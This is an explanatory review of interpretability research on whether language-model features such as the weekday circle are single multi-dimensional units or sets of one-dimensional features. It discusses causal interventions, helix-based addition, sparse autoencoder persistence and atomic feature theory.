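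Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a proof of each network's accuracy. The proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, while the same approach gave no useful guarantee from Stander and colleagues' explanation. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks. But in all the networks, each neuron used a single irreducible representation, which supports that part of the original finding.

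In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified case, a two-layer network whose neurons square their inputs, under an idealized form of training on every pair. They proved that each neuron almost surely converges to one irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. This matches the weekday plane, whose two complex parts are also a conjugate pair.

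Chughtai and colleagues' removal experiment showed that the network needs the standard representation, but it didn't test whether part of that representation would be enough. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, tested this by restricting the embeddings to chosen subspaces. Networks on this task usually memorize the training pairs long before they can answer new ones. Without a restriction, the median network took 64,050 steps to reach 95% accuracy on new pairs. Restricting the embeddings to a suitable 16-dimensional block cut the median to 150 steps. Networks restricted to half a block never reached 95%, although a partial block can still distinguish all 120 reorderings. Jeong and colleagues explain that the exact solution uses products of all the matrix entries, so the network can't implement it if some entries are missing.

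Whether the block is indivisible again depends on which symmetries the group includes. We can multiply a reordering by another on the left or on the right, and the task is symmetric under both operations. If the group includes only left multiplication, the block's 16 dimensions split into four invariant subspaces of four dimensions each. If it includes both, the block is irreducible.

In these experiments, the researchers knew the group because they had chosen the task. Jeong and colleagues caution that their subspace is undefined for tasks without algebraic structure. They also found that, even on a group task, the subspace is no better than a random one of the same size if an ordinary encoder processes the inputs first.

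Most features of language, such as being in French or mentioning food, have no obvious symmetry group. Weekday arithmetic has one, because "two days after" is one of the seven possible shifts of the week. But the symmetry is less clear in ordinary text, where moving from Friday to Saturday also changes whether most offices are open. Also, no whole number of day-steps leads from a weekday to the "weekend" point on Mistral's circle.

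## Does the network use the subspace as one unit?

The statistical tests and the symmetry criterion don't involve the network's later layers, which could use the weekday plane as one variable, two or seven. To find out which, researchers change part of an activation vector while the network is running and see how the output changes.

### Definitions based on use

Engels and colleagues considered defining features by such interventions. Their appendix starts with a set of prompts, the part M of the model that comes after the chosen layer, and a function h that turns the output scores into an answer, such as the day with the highest score. A projection P onto a subspace is a *representation space* if, for every pair of prompts j and k with activation vectors xⱼ and xₖ,

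h( M( (I − P)xⱼ + Pxₖ ) ) = h( M(xₖ) ).

The vector on the left combines the part of xₖ inside the subspace with the part of xⱼ outside it, and the model must still give prompt k's answer. The whole activation space always qualifies. A representation space is *minimal* if no other has fewer dimensions, and a minimal one with more than one dimension is a *multi-dimensional representation*. It is *reducible* if it splits into two perpendicular representation spaces, P₁ and P₂, for which

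h( M(P₁x) + M(P₂x) ) = h( M(P₁x + P₂x) ).

This means that running the two parts separately and adding their output scores gives the same answer as running them together.

This definition needs a specific set of prompts, which rules out an unsupervised search for unknown features, so Engels and colleagues preferred the statistical one. They still call this kind of reducibility important, and they list the lack of interventions as a limitation of the statistical definition.

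The alternative also has a logical problem, which their paper does not discuss. Suppose both axes of the weekday plane were representation spaces and the prompts differed only within the plane. We can get an activation with Monday's first coordinate and Tuesday's second by swapping Monday's first coordinate into a Tuesday prompt, so the model must give Monday's answer. We can get the same activation by swapping Tuesday's second coordinate into a Monday prompt, so the model must also give Tuesday's answer. It can't give both, so the plane can't be reducible.

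A minimal space is also automatically irreducible, because each part of a reducible space would be a smaller representation space. So in practice, the definitions only measure how few dimensions are enough to change the answer. Latitude and longitude, the standard example of a separable feature, would count as a single two-dimensional unit whenever the task is to name a city, because replacing only Tokyo's longitude with Cairo's doesn't change the answer from Tokyo to Cairo.

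### Moving a day around the ring

For their experiments, Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Seven starting days and delays of one to seven days give 49 prompts, and the same design for months gives 144. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month had the highest score among the valid options:

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
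| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get 7 weekday problems and 12 month problems right on average, so GPT-2 can't do the task, although it has both circles. A model can therefore have a circle without using it for calendar arithmetic. GPT-2's failure also means that the intervention evidence, from Mistral and Llama, comes from different models than the published index scores.

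The intervention takes place at the token that names the starting day. Engels and colleagues reduced the activation vectors there to their first five principal components and fitted a *circular probe*, a linear map from those components to the idealized ring. If W projects onto the five components, P is the probe and x̄ is the average activation vector over all the prompts, the edited vector is

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺( circle(new day) − PWx̄ ),

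where P⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which converts a position on the ring back into the five components. (The printed formula omits PW before the second x̄, but the dimensions don't match without it.) The result is the average vector, moved just far enough for the probe to give the new day. Everything else that distinguished the original prompt at that token is gone. Engels and colleagues removed it because other parts of the vector may also carry the original day, and "backup" circuits could use them to restore the original answer.

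The researchers paired each prompt with each of the other six days or eleven months, which gave 294 weekday and 1,584 month experiments. They measured the logit difference, which is the original answer's logit (its output score before conversion to a probability) minus the target answer's. A negative difference means the target now has the higher logit. A difference of −2.58 means the target is about 13 times as likely as the original answer.

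They also tried replacing the entire activation vector at that token, replacing only its first five principal components, and replacing the entire vector with the average. In the early layers, editing the circle worked almost as well as replacing the entire vector and usually better than replacing the five components. The comparison with the five components isn't quite fair, because that edit left the rest of the vector unchanged, and the rest may still have carried the original day. The effect fades around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the final token.

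These probes were fitted to the task itself. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in Mistral with the plane they had already found by clustering SAE directions at layer 8. They fitted one probe within that plane and compared it with the ordinary circular probe from layer 8, using both at layer 8 and at nearby layers:

| Probe fitted at layer 8 | Used at layer 8 | Used at layer 6 |
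|---|---|---|
| Ordinary circular probe | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| SAE plane | −2.01 | −2.32 |

At layer 8, the SAE plane was slightly less effective. At layer 6, the ordinary probe left the two answers about equally likely, while the SAE plane favored the target answer by about 10 to 1. Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have found a "truer", or at least more robust, feature. The result also shows that two different planes can control the answer at one layer, so a successful intervention doesn't identify a unique plane.

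Finally, they moved the point off the ring at layer 5 of Mistral, trying 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre, up to twice the ring's radius, and recorded which day scored highest. They concluded that Mistral encodes the starting day in the angle.

### Why the angle does not settle it

In these experiments, changing the point in the plane changes the answer even when the rest of the vector is replaced with its average. This shows that the plane is sufficient to change the answer, but not that it is indivisible. Moving a point in a plane of latitude and longitude could also change which city a model names, even if separate parts of the network use the two coordinates.

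The dependence on angle isn't decisive either. Suppose the later layers have a separate linear readout, or weighted sum of the two coordinates, for each day. If the weights for day d are

w_d = ( cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7) ),

a point at angle θ and distance r from the centre gives that day the score

w_d · p = r cos(θ − 2πd/7).

The cosine is largest for the day whose direction is closest to θ. Changing r multiplies all seven scores by the same number, so it doesn't change which is highest. At an angle of 20 degrees, for example, Monday scores 0.94 and Tuesday 0.85 at a distance of 1, and 1.88 and 1.71 at a distance of 2. The plane therefore divides into seven equal wedges, each centred on a day and extending 25.7 degrees to either side. A model that treats the days as seven separate directions would produce the same picture as one that represents an angle.

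Adding the delay doesn't help to distinguish them. Let R again be the rotation by one day. A network with a single circular variable could answer "b days later" by applying R b times and then reading off the day. The score for answer d would be

w_d · Rᵇp = (R⁻ᵇw_d) · p = w_(d−b) · p.

The right-hand side is the score from a table of separate readouts, in which the starting day d − b counts toward the answer d. The two accounts give the same score for every answer, at every point in the plane and for every whole-number delay, so no intervention confined to that plane can distinguish them.

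Smooth changes between days have the same weakness. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* reports that moving activations along a curved manifold changes the output distribution smoothly, and that distances along the manifold match distances between the output distributions. *Spokes, not a Ring* uses a similar method for the weekdays. It fits a smooth closed curve through the seven days' average activation vectors, then adds the difference between a point on the curve and the original day's average. Seven separate readouts would also change smoothly as the point moved along the curve. If we multiply the scores above by 10 and convert them to probabilities, the odds of Monday over Tuesday are 43 to 1 at Monday's position, 7 to 1 a quarter of the way to Tuesday, and even halfway.

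It would be more useful to find that the model itself places meaningful inputs between the days. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30, the early versions lay closer to the previous day and the late versions closer to the next. This suggests that positions between the days can carry information, but the researchers only plotted the points and didn't test whether the model uses them.

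To distinguish a shared rotation from seven separate readouts, we would have to intervene in the later layers that read the plane. We could remove neurons from these layers one at a time and measure the damage on each of the 49 prompts. If the readouts are separate, removing some neurons should affect Tuesday prompts at every delay but hardly affect most other starting days. If the rotation is shared, removing a neuron should affect all the starting days, in a pattern that follows the angle. Removing random neurons with similar activity would provide a baseline. We could also retrain only the later layers to answer every Tuesday prompt one day too late. If the answers for other starting days also shifted by a day, the model would probably be using shared machinery. The days further from Tuesday would be the most informative, because the directions for Monday and Wednesday overlap with Tuesday's.

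Either result would concern the algorithm as well as the feature, and a model could also use some third method.

### How models add numbers and days

Ordinary addition gives the best evidence about how language models compute with such structures. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number a by a straight-line component together with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line plus a circle makes a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalized helix:

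helix(a) = C [ a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100 ],

where the matrix C places the nine components in activation space. For the number 27, the period-10 circle is at seven tenths of a turn and the period-5 circle at two fifths. The period-2 circle only distinguishes odd from even, since its sine is zero at every whole number.

To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced the activation vector at that number with the fitted helix for the right one. They measured how much this raised the logit of the right answer, so here a higher number is better. The table compares the helix with the full activation vector and with the same number of principal components, at the layer where each worked best:

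| Task | Full vector | Principal components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. Removing the helix from the activation vector also hurt addition about as much as removing the entire vector, which is evidence that the model needs the helix to add. On three other tasks, principal components did better than the helix, so the models may also represent numbers in ways that the helix doesn't capture.

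Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers with the "Clock" algorithm, which rotates each circle by the second number, like the hand of a clock. For the cosine, this uses the identity

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B,

where A and B are the angles of the two numbers. The identity gives one reason to treat each circle as a unit. On the period-10 circle, 3 and 7 have the same cosine, −0.31, but after adding 1 their cosines are −0.81 and 0.31. A network that knew only the cosine couldn't compute the next one. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this multiplication in the model, and they do not know exactly how it combines the two helices.

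Llama 3.1 8B doesn't appear to rotate the weekday and month circles in this way, according to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026). For "six months after August", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same base-10 circles as in ordinary addition, and then converts 14 to February.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) showed where the addition happens. It learns a subspace whose contents can be swapped between two prompts to change the answer as a proposed algorithm predicts. Just before the multilayer perceptron (MLP, a block of neurons) in layer 18, swaps could still change the starting month or the delay separately, with more than 95% accuracy. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the answer could be swapped as a whole. A circular probe found the ring in many layers at the token naming the day or month, but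 at the final token, where the addition takes place, it could not reliably find a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

When Feucht and colleagues transferred the internal result of 6 + 8 into a month prompt, the model tended to answer February. When they transferred the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt, it tended to answer 14 (or sometimes 114). Prompts whose sums were 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although both sums stand for March. If the model had rotated around a ring of twelve months, both results would have been at the same point and therefore indistinguishable.

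The weekday ring in Llama 3.1 8B may therefore only represent which day the prompt mentions, before the calculation begins. This would explain why changing the point on a ring changes the answer, even if the model doesn't use the ring to do the addition. Feucht and colleagues caution that the mechanism may differ in other models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, where Engels and colleagues intervened. Mistral's mistakes do look more like faulty counting than faulty rotation. Mistral got all seven "seven days from" prompts wrong, although rotating a ring by seven days would return it to where it started. Of its 18 wrong weekday answers, 13 were one day too early.

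Evidence from individual neurons also suggests that the network uses the generalized helix in several pieces, one for each period, rather than as one nine-dimensional unit. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. Removing them cut the accuracy of ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form separate groups for different periods, and each group writes to the circle of its own period. Removing only the two neurons that track odd and even made neighbouring answers more likely but didn't scramble the answers altogether.

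The period-5 circle acts as a unit when we look at all the period-5 neurons together, but less so when we look at one neuron. One of these neurons multiplies two signals, which looks like an entry in a table. The first signal is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second when the delay leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. Together, the outputs of all the period-5 neurons add up to a vector whose angle gives the sum.

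### One subspace, several readers

So far we have assumed that the network uses a subspace in only one way. Interpretability researchers have debated a thought experiment in which this assumption fails. Suppose a model represents a thousand animals in a 50-dimensional subspace, with a direction for each animal. Fifty other directions in the same subspace represent attributes such as size and furriness, and each animal's direction is a combination of them. Some circuits read the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attribute directions, and the circuit for size may also process the size of houses and economies.

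If the only two attributes are furriness and size, and the direction for "rabbit" is (0.8, −0.6), then a rabbit's activation vector can be described as one unit of "rabbit" or as 0.8 of "furry" minus 0.6 of "large". Both descriptions are correct, but adding them gives (1.6, −1.2), which is twice the right vector. Halving all the strengths would fix the total, but the dictionary would then list a size of −0.3 where the size circuit reads −0.6. No sum of features gives both kinds of circuit the values they use.

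This makes circuit diagrams messy whichever features we choose. If the nodes are animals, a circuit that reads size needs a thousand incoming arrows, and if they are attributes, a circuit that looks up facts about elephants needs fifty. Every feature in the example is one-dimensional and can be read linearly, but the example violates the further assumption that a model's features add up to its activation vector.

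The main objection is that the attributes are the real features and "elephant" is just a name for a common combination of them. On this view, the model has no concept of an elephant apart from being large, grey and so on, and it can't represent a tiny, pink, furry one. Defenders of the example reply that a tiny elephant can be represented as "elephant" plus "tiny", with an overlap of around 1/√50, or 0.14, between the two directions. They also argue that the elephant direction is special because circuits respond to it. We could describe the same computation using only attributes or only individual neurons, but neither description would make the elephant circuit easy to find. The example also doesn't depend on animals being nothing more than their attributes. If we added fifty dimensions with a random component for each animal, much the same problem would remain.

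A second objection is that sparse dictionary learning might find all 1,050 features, since it can recover more features than there are dimensions. But this only works when few features are active at once. Unlike the animals, the attributes don't meet that condition, because every animal has some size and some degree of furriness.

Another critic imagined training the model on a new fact about animals, such as the Scrabble score of their names. New circuits might detect the old combination of attributes plus the new one, while old circuits still detected only the old combination, so no single "elephant" direction would serve both. The reply is that an ordinary elephant direction could also drift during training, so a careful method should report two related features in either case.

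The example is hypothetical, but the weekday plane could work in the same way. One circuit might use the full angle to identify the day, while another uses only the direction towards Saturday and Sunday to decide whether offices are open. The first circuit would use the plane as a single unit, while the second would use a separate one-dimensional feature within it. An intervention on calendar arithmetic would detect only the first use, so researchers who claim that a plane is indivisible should specify which tasks they tested it on.

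### Which maps may an intervention use?

Before researchers can swap part of an activation vector, they have to choose a map that divides it into parts. If they can use any map, an intervention can support almost any conclusion. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved this for causal abstraction, the framework behind DAS. In causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if swapping the network's internal variables has the same effect as swapping the algorithm's. Researchers use a reversible *alignment map* to convert the activation vector into the network's internal variables, make the swap, and then apply the inverse map to convert the result back.

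They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, if the alignment map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. Two of these conditions are key to the proof. First, no two inputs may produce the same activation vector. The vector then identifies the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can extract any variable that the algorithm computes. Second, some activation vector must produce each possible output. The map can then send each combination created by a swap to a vector that gives the answer the algorithm requires. The other conditions are that the possible inputs can be listed one by one and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.

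An analyst with unrestricted maps could therefore claim that a model's weekday arithmetic uses one circular variable, two variables or seven, and each claim would pass the test perfectly. This result for interventions parallels the earlier one that unrestricted maps can split any continuous distribution into independent parts.

Sutter and colleagues showed that the problem also appears in practice. They used a task in which a language model must say who received an object, and an algorithm that tracks the order of the two names. With a flexible nonlinear map, swaps agreed with the algorithm 100% of the time, even in untrained, randomly initialized models. With linear maps, agreement rose as the 410-million-parameter Pythia model improved at the task, and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. The nonlinear maps failed on names that hadn't appeared in training, so testing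 on new inputs gives some protection.

Researchers therefore have to restrict the maps, but no restriction is neutral. Linear maps may miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly, while allowing nonlinear maps leaves researchers with no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues describe this dilemma and recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear representations, and a case-by-case trade-off otherwise. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also treats the choice of maps as an open question, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly. Linear maps also cannot separate the intensity of the weekday cone from its angle, even if the network uses them for different purposes.

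Even with linear maps, an intervention can make two unrelated directions look connected, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows. Suppose one coordinate records whether a sentence's subject is a man (−1) or a woman (1), but the model doesn't use it to choose the verb. A second coordinate controls the verb, which is singular below zero and plural above. Both subjects are singular, so "man" is at (−1, −0.5) and "woman" at (1, −0.5). If we replace only the component of "man" along the diagonal (1, 1) with that of "woman", the point moves to (0, 0.5) and the verb becomes plural, so gender wrongly appears to control the verb.

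The same paper found such combinations in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. One of them, in Llama 3.1 8B, appeared to represent carrying the one in two-digit addition. Swapping it changed the answer by ten, as expected for a carry. But when the researchers removed the whole two-dimensional subspace, the model still got 98.8% of the sums right, down from 99.1%, so the subspace was hardly necessary for addition.

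This problem is less likely to affect the weekday probe, because Engels and colleagues fitted it to the names of the days and not to the model's answers. But their main intervention keeps the ring and replaces the rest of the vector with its average, so it tests only whether the ring is sufficient to control the answer. The reverse experiment would remove the ring and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. If Mistral still answered its 31 weekday prompts correctly, the ring would be one way to control the answer, but the model wouldn't need it to produce the answer.

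## Could it be a set of correlated one-dimensional features?

Changing a point in the weekday plane can change a model's answer whether the plane holds one feature or several that tend to occur together. In the 2024 note for Anthropic, Chris Olah asked what distinguishes these two cases. Olah thought it plausible that we could describe any multidimensional feature as a collection of one-dimensional ones. If so, finding such a description would not tell us much about whether the plane holds one feature or several. Olah saw continuity as a better sign. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for a single continuous feature. Olah also asked whether one set of one-dimensional features might be an especially natural description, or privileged basis.

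### Points between the days

Engels and colleagues found rings of days and months with almost nothing between neighbouring days or months. Their definition of irreducibility doesn't require these gaps to be filled, but they expected that continuity would lower the mixture index and strengthen their "subjective perception" of the ring as a real feature.

This is why they tried phrases with "very early" and "very late" in Mistral. In the plane of the first two principal components for the seven day names, the "very early" phrases landed towards the previous day and the "very late" phrases towards the next. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

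Seven separate features could produce the same picture. Suppose "very late on Tuesday" activates the Tuesday feature strongly and the Wednesday feature weakly, perhaps because texts that mention late Tuesday often go on to mention Wednesday. Their sum then lies between the two days. On the idealized ring, half a unit of each gives a midpoint 0.90 from the centre, and 0.555 units of each gives a point exactly on the circle. Some combination of two neighbouring days can produce any point in the wedge between them, so no position in the plane can rule out separate features.

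Researchers could learn more by checking whether the "very late" phrases fall outside the plane spanned by the Tuesday and Wednesday directions. A mixture of the two days always stays in that plane, while a curve from one day to the next can leave it. The researchers would first have to subtract whatever all the "very late" phrases have in common, since the model may also have a separate feature for lateness.

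A single feature doesn't have to be continuous. A network could rotate one two-dimensional variable through seven positions and never use the points between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* found little sign that the arcs between positions encode anything, which is stronger evidence against a continuous feature than against a two-dimensional one.

### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues defend the view that one-dimensional features are enough. They postulate that a model's representation of an input x is exactly

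f(x) = Az(x),

where the columns of A are M directions of length 1, and z(x) lists their strengths. No strength is negative, and at most K of them are nonzero on any input. A further condition makes the strengths recoverable. There must be a constant γ greater than 0 such that

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list of numbers v with at most 2K nonzero entries. If two different lists of strengths gave the same activation vector, their difference would have at most 2K nonzero entries and A would send it to zero, which this condition forbids.

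Their uniqueness theorem also requires that every set of K atomic features occur together, with strengths that vary enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all their combinations. Under these conditions, no other dictionary of the same kind can reproduce every activation vector with the same M and K, or with a smaller K. Any dictionary with fewer directions must use at least 2K of them on some input.

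The case K = 2 shows why. Inputs about French and food fill a plane, which a finite number of lines can't cover, so any other dictionary needs two directions that span that plane. The same is true of French and sport. These two planes meet in a line, the French direction. If the other dictionary has the same M and K, its pairs for these two planes must also share exactly one direction, which has to lie on that line.

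This would answer Olah's question about a privileged basis, because the atomic features would be the only efficient basis. It also allows more features than neurons, unlike the uniqueness theorem for independent subspaces. Peng and colleagues checked their theorems with the proof assistant Lean, but they stress that uniqueness doesn't prove that atomic features exist. They also note that someone might take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the postulate.

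The richness condition can't hold exactly for a real model, because a finite number of possible texts gives a finite set of points, which always fits on a finite number of lines. Every set of K features must also occur together, even if some of them exclude each other. For example, a single token that names a day can't name both Monday and Tuesday, although a long text can mention both.

### Directions that share a plane

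The condition on A also rules out the arrangement at the centre of this dispute. On the idealized ring, one unit of Monday plus one unit of Wednesday is

(1, 0) + (−0.22, 0.97) = (0.78, 0.97),

which is the same as 1.25 units of Tuesday. If K is 1, this causes no trouble, because Monday and Wednesday can't both be active. If K is 2, any four directions must be linearly independent, and three directions in one plane never are. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the SAEs keep between 32 and 128 features active, so the condition would apply to every set of 64 to 256 directions.

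So for any realistic K, the theorem doesn't cover seven day features that lie in one plane. It doesn't show that such features are impossible, or that the plane is a single unit. A defender of the atomic theory could reply that the days point in seven independent directions, and that the ring is a projection of them onto a plane.

Some evidence supports this reply. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted Mistral's day and month circles in three dimensions. Both circles rose and fell along the third dimension, which the usual two-dimensional plots don't show.

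How far the directions depart from the plane also matters. Suppose 99% of the squared length of each day's direction lies in the plane, and the rest points in a different perpendicular direction for each day. The seven directions are then independent, but γ is at most 0.1, so small errors in the activation vector could cause errors ten times as large in the recovered strengths.

### Finding atomic features with a small dictionary

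Real SAEs probably have fewer directions than there are features, and they reproduce activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues' second main result, the recovery principle, deals with this case. They call the share of inputs on which an atomic feature is active its prevalence. If a dictionary has room for m directions, let T(m) be the total prevalence of all the features after the m most common. A near-optimal dictionary recovers every feature whose prevalence is at least

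C × T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer features. The early features should therefore stay in the dictionary as new ones join them.

The principle depends on two assumptions about the data. Whenever one feature is active, each of the others must be inactive with at least some fixed probability. The strengths of the K active features must also cover every combination of values between 0 and 1. Features that follow a curve at constant intensity violate the second assumption. As the point moves from Tuesday to Wednesday, one strength falls while the other rises, so the two strengths trace a line or curve instead of filling a square.

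The guarantee is also much too weak to explain results from real SAEs. With K = 32, the constant C in the proof is greater than 10^2900, so the condition holds only if the dictionary is large enough for practically every feature. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and point to simulations in which SAEs recover far more features.

### How stable are real features?

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They computed about 90 million embeddings for each model and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. They matched directions between SAEs one-to-one, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and called a direction persistent if it had a match in every larger SAE.

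In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions were persistent. The table compares these figures with two other sizes, and with versions of the smaller SAEs that keep 128 features active per input instead of 32 or 64:

| SAE size | Gemini | Gemini, 128 active | Nemotron | Nemotron, 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
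| 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

Random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never have a cosine similarity of 0.7, so chance can't explain these matches. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26 to 59% of their directions. For principal components, the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%. As the recovery principle predicts, more prevalent features were more likely to persist, although the relationship was weaker in the smallest SAEs.

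But many features were not stable. Two Gemini SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on the same data from different random starting points, had matches for only 54.5% of their directions. Simulations suggest how stable features should be if atomic features exist. With 4,096 artificial features, eight of them active at a time, an average of 94 to 96% of the learned features persisted when matches required an activation correlation of at least 0.8. In the real embeddings, only 59.7% and 66.4% of features persisted in the 4,096-feature SAEs, even with a looser threshold of 0.7. The simulated SAEs had an advantage because they used the correct number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model.

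Persistence also can't distinguish atomic features from pieces of a continuous one. Suppose the embeddings contain a perfectly smooth circle, and each SAE covers it with evenly spaced directions that start at an arbitrary angle. With at least four directions, every point on the circle is within 45 degrees of one of them, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.71. Every direction in a smaller SAE would therefore have a match in every larger one, and the circle would pass the test even though none of its directions is special.

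A stricter threshold would make the test more informative. If the directions were atomic features, repeated training should place them at the same angles, whereas on a uniform, continuous circle their positions should vary between runs. Seven tight clusters, one for each day of the week, would also produce fixed positions, so the test would work best on something like the days of the year.

### Clusters that come apart

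Peng and colleagues also offer an explanation for the clusters of similar directions that Engels and colleagues used to find the weekday ring. When a dictionary is too small or allows too few active features, an SAE can combine correlated atomic features into one direction, which they call a molecule. For example, "pet" plus "cat" could form one molecule and "pet" plus "dog" another. These molecules would have similar directions because both contain "pet".

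They found signs of this in features for the first letters of words. In a Gemini SAE with 512 features, one general feature responded to words beginning with "a". With 2,048 features, separate directions for beginnings such as "ab" and "ap" responded to many of these words instead. With 131,072 features, a general "a" feature reappeared alongside the specific ones. The median cosine similarity between directions for the various "a" beginnings fell from 0.14 at a size of 32,768 to 0.01 at 131,072. The larger SAE also had twice as many active features, so the fall may not be due to size alone. In a related test, the general feature no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes when they allowed the smaller SAEs more active features.

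Each direction in the weekday clusters could combine a general "day of the week" feature with a feature for a specific day. GPT-2's weekday structure is a cone, and the general feature could be its axis. A large enough SAE should then separate the general feature from the seven specific ones. If the specific directions became almost perpendicular, clustering by cosine similarity would no longer group them. If they instead stayed close to a single plane, the general feature would not explain the flat ring.

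### A loop made from activations

In an appendix that addresses the circles more directly, Peng and colleagues argue that correlations between the activations of one-dimensional features are enough to produce a manifold, even if the features' directions have no special arrangement.

First, they gave Gemini the 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31" and identified twelve features related to months in the largest SAE. They recorded how strongly each feature responded to each date. The principal components of these strengths formed a manifold, as did those of the full embeddings. The second example used 374 colours, written as the hexadecimal codes that web pages use, and eight features related to colour. Both analyses used only the strengths z and left out the directions A.

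A smaller version with weekdays shows how this works. Take seven features with perpendicular directions. If exactly one is active at a time, every pair of days is equally far apart and nothing puts them in a ring. Now suppose each day also activates its two neighbours at a strength of 0.62. For Monday, the strengths from Monday to Sunday are

(1, 0.62, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.62),

and the lists for the other days are shifted copies. The first two principal components of these seven lists place the days on a regular heptagon in calendar order and account for 85% of the variance. Correlated features can therefore explain the order of the days, which unrelated features in superposition can't.

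But a flat, two-dimensional ring would give an SAE the same seven numbers. Suppose one direction points to each day, and we take an activation's dot product with each direction and set negative results to zero. At Monday's point, the Monday direction gives 1, the Tuesday and Sunday directions each give 0.62, and the rest give 0. A trained SAE learns its own weights for this step and keeps only the strongest responses, so its numbers would differ. But directions that lie close together would still tend to respond to the same inputs.

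Leaving A out of the analysis therefore doesn't remove its influence. The SAE calculated the strengths from the embeddings, and the arrangement of directions in those embeddings may be why neighbouring months respond together. Peng and colleagues conclude that the loops arise "purely from correlation in activations", but their experiment doesn't show whether the correlations produced the loop or the reverse. It does support their more modest claim that circles are consistent with atomic features.

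The choice of features adds further doubt, because the researchers picked the month and colour features, and decided which colours to keep, by exploring the data. Twelve features that rise and fall in turn through the year will form a loop whatever their origin. A fairer test would fix the selection rule in advance and apply it to many concepts, including some with no expected shape.

All of these experiments used text embeddings, whereas the weekday rings come from internal layers of models that generate text. An embedding summarizes a whole passage, while an internal activation vector belongs to one token and also carries information that later layers use. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions on these internal layers next.

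### One count, two descriptions

Both descriptions work for the running character count that Gurnee and colleagues studied inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and looked for features that follow this count.

The researchers found ten features, each active over a range of character counts. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65. Later features covered wider ranges, and two were active at most counts. The researchers then averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance. Adding up the ten features alone reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

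A weighted sum of the activations could also predict the count with an R² of 0.985. A curve that bends through six dimensions can still progress steadily in one of them, so this fit doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single line.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a one-dimensional representation would work badly. To keep 150 counts far enough apart in one dimension, some activation vectors would have to be very long. A matrix also can't rotate a one-dimensional quantity, and the model needs a rotation to detect that a line of text is nearly full. Certain attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, rotate the curve for the current count to align it with a second curve for the line width. They match each count to a slightly larger width, so the match is strongest shortly before the line of text is full. In one such head, the rotation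 raises the cosine similarity between matching points from about 0.25 to almost 1.

The feature description covers the same computation with more parts. Features for the current count and the line width together activate features for the distance to the end of the line, which combine with a feature for the planned next word to predict a line break. If the line width also had ten features, describing the first step could require up to 100 pairs. The curve description replaces these pairs with one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra burden of the feature description a "complexity tax".

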